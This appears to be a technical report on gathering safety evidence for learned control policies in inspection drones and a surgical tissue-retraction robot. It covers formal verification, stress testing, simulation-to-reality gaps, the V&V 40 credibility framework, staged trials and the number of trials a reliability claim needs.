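| Taxiing an aircraft by camera, with generated images | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Recognising objects despite tiny camera movements | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Image classification, chosen to be hard | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

The quadrotor problem is the closest to the inspection drones. The tools had to check whether a learned controller always brings the drone closer to a stable state. Closeness is measured by a learned function that, like stored energy, must keep decreasing. Two tools solved all 80 cases, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. No other tool solved more than nine. The simulated drone moves in only two dimensions, and a small network replaces its equations of motion, so the proofs also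 depend on how well that network imitates a real quadrotor.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one and the tool in fourth place gave 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. The mathematics also usually assumes exact numbers, but computers store rounded ones, so a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. An assessor should therefore want a second tool to confirm an important proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

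### Following the policy and the machine together

Each ACAS Xu property covers a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on the whole sequence of advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) therefore includes the aircraft's motion in the proof, using reachability analysis to verify two simplified collision avoidance systems.

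The reachable states at time t are all the states that the machine could be in at that moment, given every permitted starting state, as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines them. The system is safe up to time T if none of the states reachable by then is unsafe. A tool usually calculates them step by step:

1. Start with the set of possible states.
2. Bound the actions that the policy could choose anywhere in that set.
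3. Apply the equations of motion to find every state that could follow, rounding outwards when the exact shape is too complicated.
4. Check whether the new set touches an unsafe state, then repeat.

Suppose the gap between the two drones is 40 to 42 metres and they close at 15 to 17 metres per second. If neither brakes, the gap is 23 to 27 metres after one second and 6 to 12 metres after two. The range of possible gaps has grown from 2 metres wide to 6, and the analysis must cover everything the policy might do across it. Outward rounding widens the range further, so the tool may report that a collision is possible when it isn't.

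Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and traced each group back, one second at a time, to see whether it could begin from a permitted starting state. They rounded the position, heading and speed before passing them to the network, which left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one.

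This method usually took less than a minute to find starting states from which the original networks, without any rounding, also let the aircraft collide. The tests assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flew straight, all of which favoured the system. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks' advice turned it back into that path.

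A check of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes, proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 305 to 366 metres per second). The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to fly the rounded version. The proof also checked for collisions only once per second.

Bak and Tran then compared their method with random testing. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights and were about to reach the same height. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so at least 93 of them contained none. A developer who ran only one batch would very probably have seen no collisions, even though the system was unsafe.

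### A verified tissue-retraction policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) applies verification to a task much like the tissue arm's. In its simulation of a kidney operation, one arm of a da Vinci robot grips the fat covering the kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. The policy receives the gripper's state and position, the position of its current target and the distance between them. At each step it moves the gripper half a millimetre forwards or backwards along an axis, or leaves it still.

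One policy learned with a penalty for leaving a safe workspace or touching an organ, and another learned without it. Of the 11 safety properties, five concern approaching the tumour and six concern lifting the fat. Each property covers one side of the workspace and requires one action to score lower than another throughout a box of inputs. The tool bounded the scores with intervals and kept splitting the box until it could decide whether the property held in each part. The violation rate is the share of the box where the property fails.

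The average violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. Both policies exposed the tumour about equally well, so the penalty barely reduced performance. The most worrying result was on the side towards the spine, where the policy trained with the penalty still violated the property in 24.4% of the box, compared with 91.4% for the other policy. Its average was much lower mainly because nine of its 11 rates were zero.

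Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That would be true only if the policy entered the failing part of the box no more often than uniform sampling would. If the property fails in 3% of the box and a policy spends half its time there, it violates the property half the time. In 1,000 simulated runs, their policy rarely entered the states where the properties failed, which is reassuring, but this evidence comes from the simulations, not the proof.

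Another policy was penalised for violating only three of the limits, including the one towards the spine. It had no violations on that side, but it violated a limit on another side throughout the box. Adding penalties can therefore move violations from one side to another, so an assessor should see the violation rate for every property.

### What the properties leave out

The 11 properties concern the gripper's position and set no limit on force, so a policy could satisfy all of them and still tear the tissue. A proof about force would need the same uncertain model of stretching tissue that a force barrier needs.

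Sometimes nobody knows which property to specify. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers conditions under which a network gives a certain output, then tries to prove them. Engineers still have to judge whether these are the right conditions for safety.

Properties are much harder to prove when the policy relies on camera images. "If the artery is within 4 millimetres, don't approach it" is a clear requirement, but no one can express it as upper and lower limits on thousands of pixels. Engineers often prove a weaker property instead, that the output stays the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. That proof doesn't cover smoke, blood or a smear on the lens, which change the image much more.

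The competition included two ways around this. In the object recognition problem, the limits covered all the images that a small camera movement could produce, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, whereas breathing alone can move tissue by several millimetres. In the taxiing problem, researchers attached the controller to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, which makes a proof practical, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

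The tissue arm's developer could avoid much of this by keeping vision separate from the policy. One component would estimate the distance to the artery, and the policy would receive that estimate along with the force and the gripper's position. A tool could then prove properties of the policy for every distance within the estimate's stated error. The developer would still need test evidence that the vision component stays within that error.

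### Searching for likely failures

A search program needs only a simulator, so it can handle camera images, soft tissue and several drones at once. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out in detail, uses reinforcement learning against the system it tests. The learning program controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft, and earns a reward when the system fails:

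- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), where p is the probability of the disturbance x in state s.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses the miss distance, which is how far the aircraft were from a near collision.
- If the run ends in a failure, it loses nothing and may receive a bonus.

The miss distance steers the search towards failures before it has found one. The first term matters because almost any drone will crash in extreme enough wind. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the program looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution, and a drone would crash either after two gusts of two standard deviations or after one of four followed by calm. The first sequence is about 55 times as likely, so the search ranks it higher, and engineers should fix that failure first.

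Lee and colleagues searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, the family that ACAS Xu belongs to, and found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so one started climbing from below the other. Some of the other failures required unusual behaviour, such as a pilot first steering against the advice.

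The search found failures in 18 of the 100 encounters. This 18% isn't a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the disturbances. For the other 82 encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether failure was impossible or the search had missed one.

A variant of the method runs two versions of a system and looks for disturbances that make the new version fail but not the old one. The inspection company could use it before each update, since a retrained policy may be better on average and still fail in encounters that the previous version handled. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original search with deep reinforcement learning and more efficiently found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020)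 applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

An adversarial search can also ignore probability and look for the worst case, as the opponent that beat KataGo did. For the tissue arm, the adversary might control the patient's breathing, grip slippage and delays in the force reading. This suits situations where the robot must never injure a patient, but it often finds combinations of events too unlikely to be worth fixing. Both kinds of search find failures in simulation, so engineers have to check whether the real machine fails in the same way.

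### Coverage when the policy chooses where to go

An assessor will want to know how much of the operating domain the tests covered. For the drones, the company could divide wind speed into four bands, wind direction into eight, approach angle into 12 and position error into three. One simulated flight in each of the resulting 1,152 combinations would cover the starting conditions.

Testing from every starting state wouldn't cover the states that follow, because the policy determines which of those the drone reaches. If the policy always turns away at a gap of 60 metres, no test flight reaches a gap of 20 metres, so the results don't show what the policy would do there. A late message or a hard gust could still put the drone in that position. After retraining, the policy may turn at 30 metres and pass through different states, so the old coverage record no longer applies.

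The company should therefore record the conditions it set separately from the states the policy visited. A state may be unvisited because the policy safely avoids it or because the tests never pushed the policy towards it. To find out which, testers can start simulations in that state or use a search program to try to reach it. If the policy has few inputs, they can also prove a property for the whole unvisited region.

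Counting time steps exaggerates coverage. Brat warns that neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so randomly dividing them into training and test images makes a network look better than it is. Consecutive moments in a flight are also similar, so 1,000 of them test the policy far less thoroughly than 1,000 separate encounters. Brat's group built several test sets, each further from the training data, to see where performance fell. The inspection company could do the same with wind by raising it past the 8-metre-per-second limit to check that the policy doesn't fail just beyond it.

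### Choosing between proof and search

A proof is worth attempting when the policy has a few numerical inputs, the requirement is a clear limit and engineers know the machine's equations of motion well. The drones' encounter policy may meet these conditions if it uses only positions and speeds. A policy that controls the tissue arm directly from camera images does not, so most of the evidence for it has to come from search. Even for the drones, engineers should search briefly for failures before attempting a proof, because one counterexample saves hours of trying to prove something false.

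| Ask of a proof | Ask of a search |
|---|---|
| Does the formula match the safety requirement in plain language? | Does the program's definition of failure match the hazard? |
| Which parts of the operating domain lie outside the region? | Which disturbances could the program change, and how far? |
| Does it cover one decision or the whole movement, and with which equations? | Where did the probabilities of the disturbances come from? |
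| How many questions did the tool leave unanswered? | How many simulations did it run, and which states did they miss? |
| Did a second tool agree, using the same weights as the machine? | Did it find faults that someone had planted on purpose? |

The last question about search is useful because a search may find nothing only because it is weak. The competition tests verification tools with problems that contain hidden counterexamples. The company could likewise train a policy that ignores drones approaching from the left, then check whether the search program finds the fault. If it does, an empty result for the real policy is more convincing. The company would still need representative trials to estimate how often the real policy fails.

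## From simulation to tissue and to flight

Most of the proofs and searches for failures concern a simulated machine. The simulation gap is the difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and in the real world. An experiment on a task similar to the tissue arm's shows that engineers can't determine the size of this gap from simulated results alone.

In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take a retractor from a surgeon's hand and keep the tissue where the surgeon had put it. The policy learned by imitating a scripted program in a simulator, without any real examples of the task. The team tested it on a phantom, an artificial abdomen, with the retractor in 50 positions that two surgeons had chosen. They also trained versions of the policy that each lacked one feature. In the table, "held" means that the tissue stayed in place after the surgeon let go.

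| Version of the policy | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, real robot | Held, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice at recovering from bad positions | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half the training data | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No smoothing of the path | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No image mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The mask blanks out everything in the camera image except the retractor. The version without a mask ranked second in simulated grasps but last, by a wide margin, on the real robot. The simulator also contained no deformable tissue, so it could measure only how far the retractor moved, not whether the tissue stayed in place.

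### Where the gap comes from

Some simulators don't model how soft tissue stretches and tears. *FF-SRL* (2025) lists three used for surgical robot learning that don't simulate deformable objects. Others model this with rough values. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues built a simulator from depth images of a rabbit's organs but gave the organs a typical stiffness rather than one fitted to the animal.

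During surgery, blood hides the edge of an artery and makes tissue slippery, and electric cutting tools fill the camera's view with smoke. Testers can imitate the look of blood with red dye, but a patch of dye doesn't keep spreading the way blood from a cut vessel does.

Even on a clean phantom, relying on camera images introduces errors that are absent in simulation, where the exact position of everything is available. In *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026), the simulated robot gets the tissue's edge directly from the computer model, while the real robot needs image software to find it, starting from points that a person has marked. The simulated results therefore exclude this software's errors.

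In many surgical instruments, cables run from motors outside the patient to a joint near the tip. The cables stretch and rub, so the tip can lag behind the position that the motor sensors indicate. The tissue arm's 3.5-millimetre boundary includes 1.5 millimetres for position error, and the error from a worn cable could use up much of that.

Sensor delays are easy to overlook. Yee and colleagues recorded surgeons' movements with sensors clipped to ordinary instruments, and the depth reading arrived 325 milliseconds later than the angle reading. When they corrected for this delay, the trained policy lifted the tissue in 81% of simulated runs, compared with 19% without the correction. The uncorrected policy matched held-out recordings slightly better, so a developer who relied only on that comparison would have chosen it.

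Delay also makes an error in stiffness worse. If breathing moves the tissue arm's fold at 5 millimetres per second and the force reading is 0.1 seconds late, the fold stretches by half a millimetre before the policy can react. The pull rises by 0.2 newtons in soft fat, which needs 0.4 newtons per millimetre of stretch, and by 0.5 newtons in scarred tissue, which needs 1 newton per millimetre.

For drones, the difficulty is in simulating air and batteries rather than tissue. A simple simulator calculates each propeller's thrust from the square of its speed, leaving out gusts around a pylon and the downwash from another drone passing overhead. It may also assume a full battery. A loaded inspection drone might be able to lift 1.5 times its weight at 4.2 volts per battery cell. If top propeller speed falls in proportion to voltage, it could lift only 1.04 times its weight at 3.5 volts. Because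 the drone has to tilt to brake while still holding itself up, it could then slow down at only about 2.9 metres per second squared. If the company had assumed 4, the drone would need 11 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, rather than the expected 8 metres.

People differ from their simulated versions too. A scripted surgeon holds the retractor in a plausible way every time, but a real one may tug at it, pause or change the plan. A simulated pilot always presses the right button after a fixed delay, which a real pilot may not do.

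### Randomising, measuring and retraining

Developers have three main ways to narrow the gap. With domain randomisation, the simulator draws new settings ξ for every episode, such as tissue stiffness, lighting, wind and delay. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where J is the total reward and p(ξ) is the range of settings the developer chose. If the policy copes with all of them, the real world may look like one more variation.

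The same idea works with real recordings. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added 50 demonstrations from varied camera angles to 120 from a fixed one. The retrained policy succeeded in 18 of 22 trials from angles absent from its training data.

Domain randomisation protects only against variations the developer thought to include. If the simulator doesn't model bleeding, no setting will produce it. The formula also maximises an average, so a policy can do badly on the stiffest tissue if that tissue is rare in p(ξ). Widening the ranges may make the policy cautious everywhere. Wang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing the background from the images, which left the policy less to adapt to but made the robot depend on the software that masks the background.

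System identification means measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator until it matches. Engineers typically send the same commands to both and choose the simulator settings that minimise the squared differences between their movements. Yee and colleagues moved a robot arm back and forth at increasing speed and fitted a pure delay of 85 milliseconds plus a gradual lag of 205 milliseconds.

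Basing a simulator on measurements works for motors because engineers can test them for hours, but a surgical team can't do the same to a patient's artery before the operation. Measurements also go out of date. When Yee and colleagues redesigned their recording device, its delay in measuring depth fell from 349 milliseconds to about 60, so any simulator that kept the old figure would have been wrong.

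Two different sets of simulator settings can also fit the same data. A stiff fold of tissue in a slipping gripper may give similar force readings to a soft fold held firmly, but the two require different responses.

The third method is fine-tuning on real data. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich used a version of it for Swift, a racing drone trained by reinforcement learning. They flew the drone for under a minute, modelled how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and continued training in the corrected simulator. This avoided most of the crashes that trial and error in the air would have caused.

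Developers of surgical robots have far less freedom to experiment. Yee and colleagues retrained their policy on 849 demonstrations from live rabbits. Starting from a policy trained on dead rabbits helped only when live data were scarce, and they conclude that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. Their evidence for this is weak because they compared how well the policies matched recordings, a measure their own simulations had shown to be misleading, and never ran the policy trained on dead tissue in a live animal.

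Fine-tuning also produces a new policy, so the company has to repeat the proofs and failure searches it ran on the old one. It should keep some real data out of training to test the new policy.

### When a simulator counts as evidence

A simulator can be good enough for one question and useless for another. V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), therefore ties the required evidence to a specific use. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) follows the same approach. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained its nine steps in a talk of the same title. In shortened form, the company has to:

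1. State the question of interest, which must be about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the simulator will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which is the possibility that a wrong simulation leads to a wrong decision and harms someone.
4. Choose the evidence and set a target for each part of it. For bench tests, the lowest grade might be a single sample and the highest a statistically relevant number.
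5. Explain in advance why that evidence would be enough, preferably in a Pre-Submission to the FDA.
6. Collect the evidence, judge again whether it is enough, and report the limitations.

V&V 40 bases model risk on how much the decision depends on the simulation and how bad a wrong decision would be. A company can therefore lower model risk by adding bench tests, without improving the simulator.

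The FDA's guidance doesn't specify how much credibility a submission needs. It covers models based on physics and excludes standalone models learned from data. For the tissue arm, it would apply to the simulated fat but not to the policy network that controls how the arm pulls on it.

The exclusion matters more as developers start to train the simulator itself. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests surgical policies in a learned simulator and compares the results with those from a real robot. The evaluators count a physically impossible event in a simulated run as a failure only if they attribute it to a poor action by the policy. This is reasonable, but it makes the success rate depend partly on their judgement about the cause.

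### One claim about the tissue arm

Suppose the company wants to claim that breathing never raises the pull on the fold above 4 newtons. The figures are illustrative.

The question of interest is whether the policy keeps the pull below 4 newtons for every stiffness and breathing pattern in the operating domain. In the context of use, the simulator runs 10,000 combinations and reports the highest pull. Bench tests cover a small selection of them, and a mechanical clutch slips at 5 newtons. The consequences of a wrong answer are serious because the robot could tear tissue beside an artery. The company relies less on the simulator because of the clutch and the bench tests, but most of the evidence for the claim still comes from the simulator.

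For the comparison with measurements, engineers mount fat from ten animals on a platform that moves like a breathing abdomen. They write down the simulator's prediction before each test, so that nobody can adjust the settings afterwards to fit. They then add up the uncertainty:

| Item | Pull |
|---|---|
| Highest pull in simulation | 3.2 N |
| Largest amount by which a measurement exceeded its prediction | 0.6 N |
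| Change when the simulator uses smaller time steps | 0.1 N |
| Allowance for living tissue being stiffer than excised tissue | 0.2 N |
| Total | 4.1 N |

The claim fails, although the simulator alone gave a margin of 20%. The company could train the policy to pull less, exclude the stiffest tissue, or measure more specimens to justify a smaller allowance. Even a total of 3.9 newtons would not show that 4 newtons is a safe limit, because that depends on the force at which living tissue tears.

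The tests must also put the specimens in the states that the trained policy produces. A simulator may be accurate for gentle, straight pulls but wrong for a twist that the policy learned because it earned more reward. Engineers should therefore run the finished policy on the bench, as well as testing the fat with a standard machine.

Aviation's closest equivalent to V&V 40 is probably NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, which followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers rate a simulation on factors such as verification, validation, the quality of its input data and the uncertainty of its results. NASA wrote the standard for its own programmes, so the FAA and EASA don't have to accept a good rating. In 2021, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a recommended practice for aircraft makers who want to replace some certification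 flight tests with flight models. Neither document was written for a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses during training.

The drone company can still use the method. It might ask whether each drone can stop within 8 metres at any permitted payload and battery level, predict the stopping distance for several combinations, and then measure it. The low-battery calculation above suggests the answer would be no.

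### From phantom to patient

Staged trials add real conditions a few at a time, so engineers can tell which one caused a new failure. The criteria in this table for moving to the next stage are suggestions for the tissue arm.

| Stage | What it adds | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Real cameras, cables, delays and surgeons | Force and distance limits hold, every backup works, and forces match the predictions within the stated error |
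| Excised tissue | Slipping, tearing and differences between specimens | The limits hold on animals whose tissue wasn't in the training data, and the team can explain every failure |
| Live animal | Breathing, blood flow, smoke and healing | Surgeons take over in time, later examination finds no hidden injury, and new kinds of failure have stopped appearing |
| First patients | Human anatomy, disease and earlier operations | Independent reviewers approve each step from easy tissue towards tissue near the artery |

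A human assistant is the natural comparison for the tissue arm in phantom tests. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* kept the same lead surgeon for a simulated gallbladder operation and changed only the assistant, which was either its autonomous system or a person at one of three skill levels. Using a different surgeon in each group would have made it impossible to separate the assistant's effect from the surgeon's.

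*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test on excised tissue. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders it hadn't seen before, and it succeeded every time without anyone correcting its movements. The policy learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, from about 18,000 demonstrations. One network picks the next step or a correction and puts it into words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a second network turns the words into movement.

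The procedure has 17 steps, so even if each step succeeded 99% of the time, all 17 would succeed only 84% of the time. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by also recording how people recover from mistakes. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. Self-correction can fix a missed grasp, which the robot can retry, but not a cut through the wrong tube.

People had also made the task easier. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prepared the specimens for the training data. They dissected each one until both tubes were clearly visible, put a rack underneath to prevent tearing and clamped the duct to keep bile in. They excluded about 10% of specimens for unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A third robot arm held the gallbladder up in a fixed position that people had chosen. Holding it up is close to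 the tissue arm's job, but no policy controlled the third arm. The policy did pull on the gallbladder's neck with another arm.

In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. The study falls short of what clinical approval would need because it leaves out bleeding, breathing and dissection, and because eight specimens are too few to establish a low failure rate. Repeated attempts on one specimen add less evidence than their number suggests. *EndoRSI* (2026) reports 231 attempts to steer an endoscope through six pig windpipes but counts only the windpipes as independent.

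Mazza and colleagues tested one type of policy on a phantom, then on excised pig bowel, then in live pigs. The policy had to grip a loop of bowel where the surgeon pointed and pull it straight. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the phantom and 12 of 15 on excised bowel. In two of the three failures on excised bowel, the gripper caught two loops at once and still finished the pull, so a test of tension alone would have counted these trials as successes. For live pigs, the team reports only examples, including failed grasps that it attributes to the policy's poor depth perception.

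### Live animals, and no patients yet

Autonomous suturing was tested in live animals before learned policies were. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched two segments of a live pig's bowel together in 2016, through a large incision and with considerable human help. In 2022 a new version did the same in four live pigs by keyhole surgery. STAR followed a plan that engineers had programmed and relied on markers that people had put on the tissue. The markers removed much of the difficulty of recognising tissue through a camera, so STAR's success is little evidence of how well a policy would work on unmarked tissue.

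The live-animal result closest to the tissue arm comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025), which announced that a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the SurRoL simulator had retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel with no further training on the real robot. *FF-SRL* lists SurRoL among three simulators that lack deformable objects. Either the team had improved it since, or the policy did not need realistic simulated tissue because it could keep correcting itself from the camera image. The announcement does not report success rates, forces or injuries. Clinical validation normally requires patients, although MedTech Spectrum called this test the "first clinical validation of autonomous surgery".

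Yee and colleagues describe their work on live rabbits in much more detail. They compared 31 designs in simulation and ran the best one on a dead rabbit for about 18 minutes in total. They then retrained it on live-animal recordings and set pass marks before checking the result. One pass mark allowed the policy to switch on the electric cutting tool wrongly in at most 5% of cases, and it did so in 1.9%.

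The policy removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, the robot's joint-limit protection stopped the arm before the policy could act, and a surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. While the policy was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of their entry points in the abdominal wall, well under the limit of 5 millimetres. In simulation, 19% of runs had shown excessive strain at those points, so the gap between simulation and reality can also make a policy look worse than it is.

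The policy was in control for only 66 seconds across the three operations. The surgeon positioned the instruments and signalled which phase of the operation had begun, because the phase-recognition software matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of control steps. In two of the three successful cases, only four of the six starting measurements were within the range of the demonstrations. Even though these cases succeeded, a company that defined its operating domain by that range would have had to refuse both handovers. The results justify further animal work, but they come from one day and one operation per animal, so they can't support a claim about rare injuries in people.

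The Next Web's 2026 article *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* describes robots that surgeons controlled remotely, not robots operating under a learned policy. None of the learned policies described here has operated on a patient.

Teams in the largest public programme, ARPA-H's Autonomous Interventions and Robotics, could also meet every milestone without treating a patient. ARPA-H chose seven teams in August 2026, according to Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026). Four are building robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels, and Stanford University is building a tiny magnetic device that breaks up and removes clots. Siemens Healthineers, which leads one of the four robot teams, plans to use reinforcement learning for part of the navigation. The teams must demonstrate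 autonomous functions on a bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and whole interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months, in about August 2031.

The programme may contribute more to simulation evidence. ARPA-H is paying another company, Kitware, to build a shared simulator for testing the four robots, and all its data and software will be public. According to ARPA-H's *AIR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, eligibility rules guard against conflicts of interest between robot builders and simulator builders, which gives the robot teams an independent test. Once the simulator is public, though, developers can train in it, so the evaluators will need to keep some test cases secret.

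### From the test bench to open air

Drone developers can repeat a test hundreds of times and can afford to lose a drone. For the two inspection drones, the stages might be:

| Stage | What it adds | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The real flight computer, connected to simulated sensors and motors | Outputs match those of the trained policy, and the total reaction time stays within 0.2 seconds |
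| Enclosed flight | Real motors, batteries and airflow, inside a net | Each drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared with a full payload and a low battery, and the backup works |
| Flight over empty ground | Wind, satellite navigation errors and lost messages | Miss distances match the predictions, and the drones stay in their area after every planted fault |
| Wider operation | Other aircraft, people below and months of wear | The company extends the route one section at a time and returns to an earlier stage after an unexplained event |

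In the first two stages, the team can simulate one of the drones. A real drone flies in an empty hall while its computer receives position reports for the simulated one. The team can then rehearse a head-on encounter at full speed without risking a collision.

The best-known result from enclosed flight comes from Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions around a seven-gate course using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races. In April 2025, a Delft University of Technology drone with a single forward-facing camera beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. Both results show that a policy trained largely in simulation can control a real drone at speeds where small errors matter.

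Swift's racing results are weak evidence for flight approval, because racing rewards speed and tolerates crashes. Swift lost ten of its 25 races, four after a collision with the opponent and four after a collision with a gate. That crash rate would be unacceptable for inspection drones, which fly more slowly but face gusts, traffic and people below. Swift had also trained for one course, with gate positions known in advance.

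Crewed test aircraft allow a different route, because a pilot on board can take over. In August 2020, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest between AI agents in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). Testing then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 test flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The opponents and weapons in these flights were still simulated. DefenseScoop quoted the programme manager as reporting no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

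The team later flew the aircraft against real opponents. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team started with defensive manoeuvres and only then let the aircraft fly nose to nose with another, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team had fail-safes in place and that, according to a DARPA video, the X-62A never broke the human norms for safe flight.

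The X-62A programme is the strongest evidence here that learned agents can fly a full-size aircraft in demanding conditions. But these were military tests in restricted airspace, with specially trained pilots on board and a conventional system ready to take over. A civil regulator would want to know how often the agents fail without those protections, and the published accounts don't include that failure rate. The tests began with a simulated opponent, then used a real one at a distance, and then moved to close passes. The inspection company could follow the same order, but its drones have no pilot on board, so its backup has to work before the first close pass.

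## How many trials a safety claim needs

The surgical robot that clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders succeeded every time. A robot that fails on three specimens in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time, so eight successes don't rule out a failure rate that high. Engineers can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run with no failures. For rare harms, showing that the rate is low enough soon takes an impractical number of trials.

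### The bound after a clean run

Let p be the probability that one trial fails. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. An assessor finds the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A policy with a higher failure rate would complete all n trials less than 5% of the time. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eight successes out of eight give a limit of 31%. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

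| Claim | Clean trials needed | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Drone policy fails in at most 1 encounter in 200 | 598 | 299 hours at two encounters per hour |
| Drone policy fails in at most 1 encounter in 2,000 | 5,990 | 2,995 hours |
| Tissue arm injures the artery in at most 1 operation in 50,000 | About 150,000 | 30 years at 5,000 operations a year |
| At most one failure per million flight hours | About 3 million hours | Ten years for 100 drones flying eight hours a day |
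| At most one failure per billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours | Ten thousand years for the same fleet |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95% describes how hard it is for an unreliable system to pass the test. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the system is safe.

A good system can also fail this test. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, a policy that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would have to fail only about once in 58,000 trials. A company can design the test to allow one failure, but then it needs about 4,740 trials to support the same limit.

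*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing takes far too long to establish the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. The table supports both views, since a drone company can run enough trials to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 2,000 encounters but not one in a billion hours.

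### Trials that count for less

The drone company can stage encounters over empty ground instead of waiting for its drones to meet. At one a minute, it can finish 5,990 in 100 hours. But encounters on the same afternoon have the same wind, batteries and satellite positions, so they aren't independent.

Suppose the company flies 100 encounters a day for 30 days, and the policy fails only in a wind direction that lasts all day. For wind, the sample size is 30 days rather than 3,000 encounters, so the policy could still fail on up to 9.5% of days. Similarly, 300 clean grips in ten patients are a sample of ten patients. Repeating an identical simulation with a frozen policy provides no new evidence.

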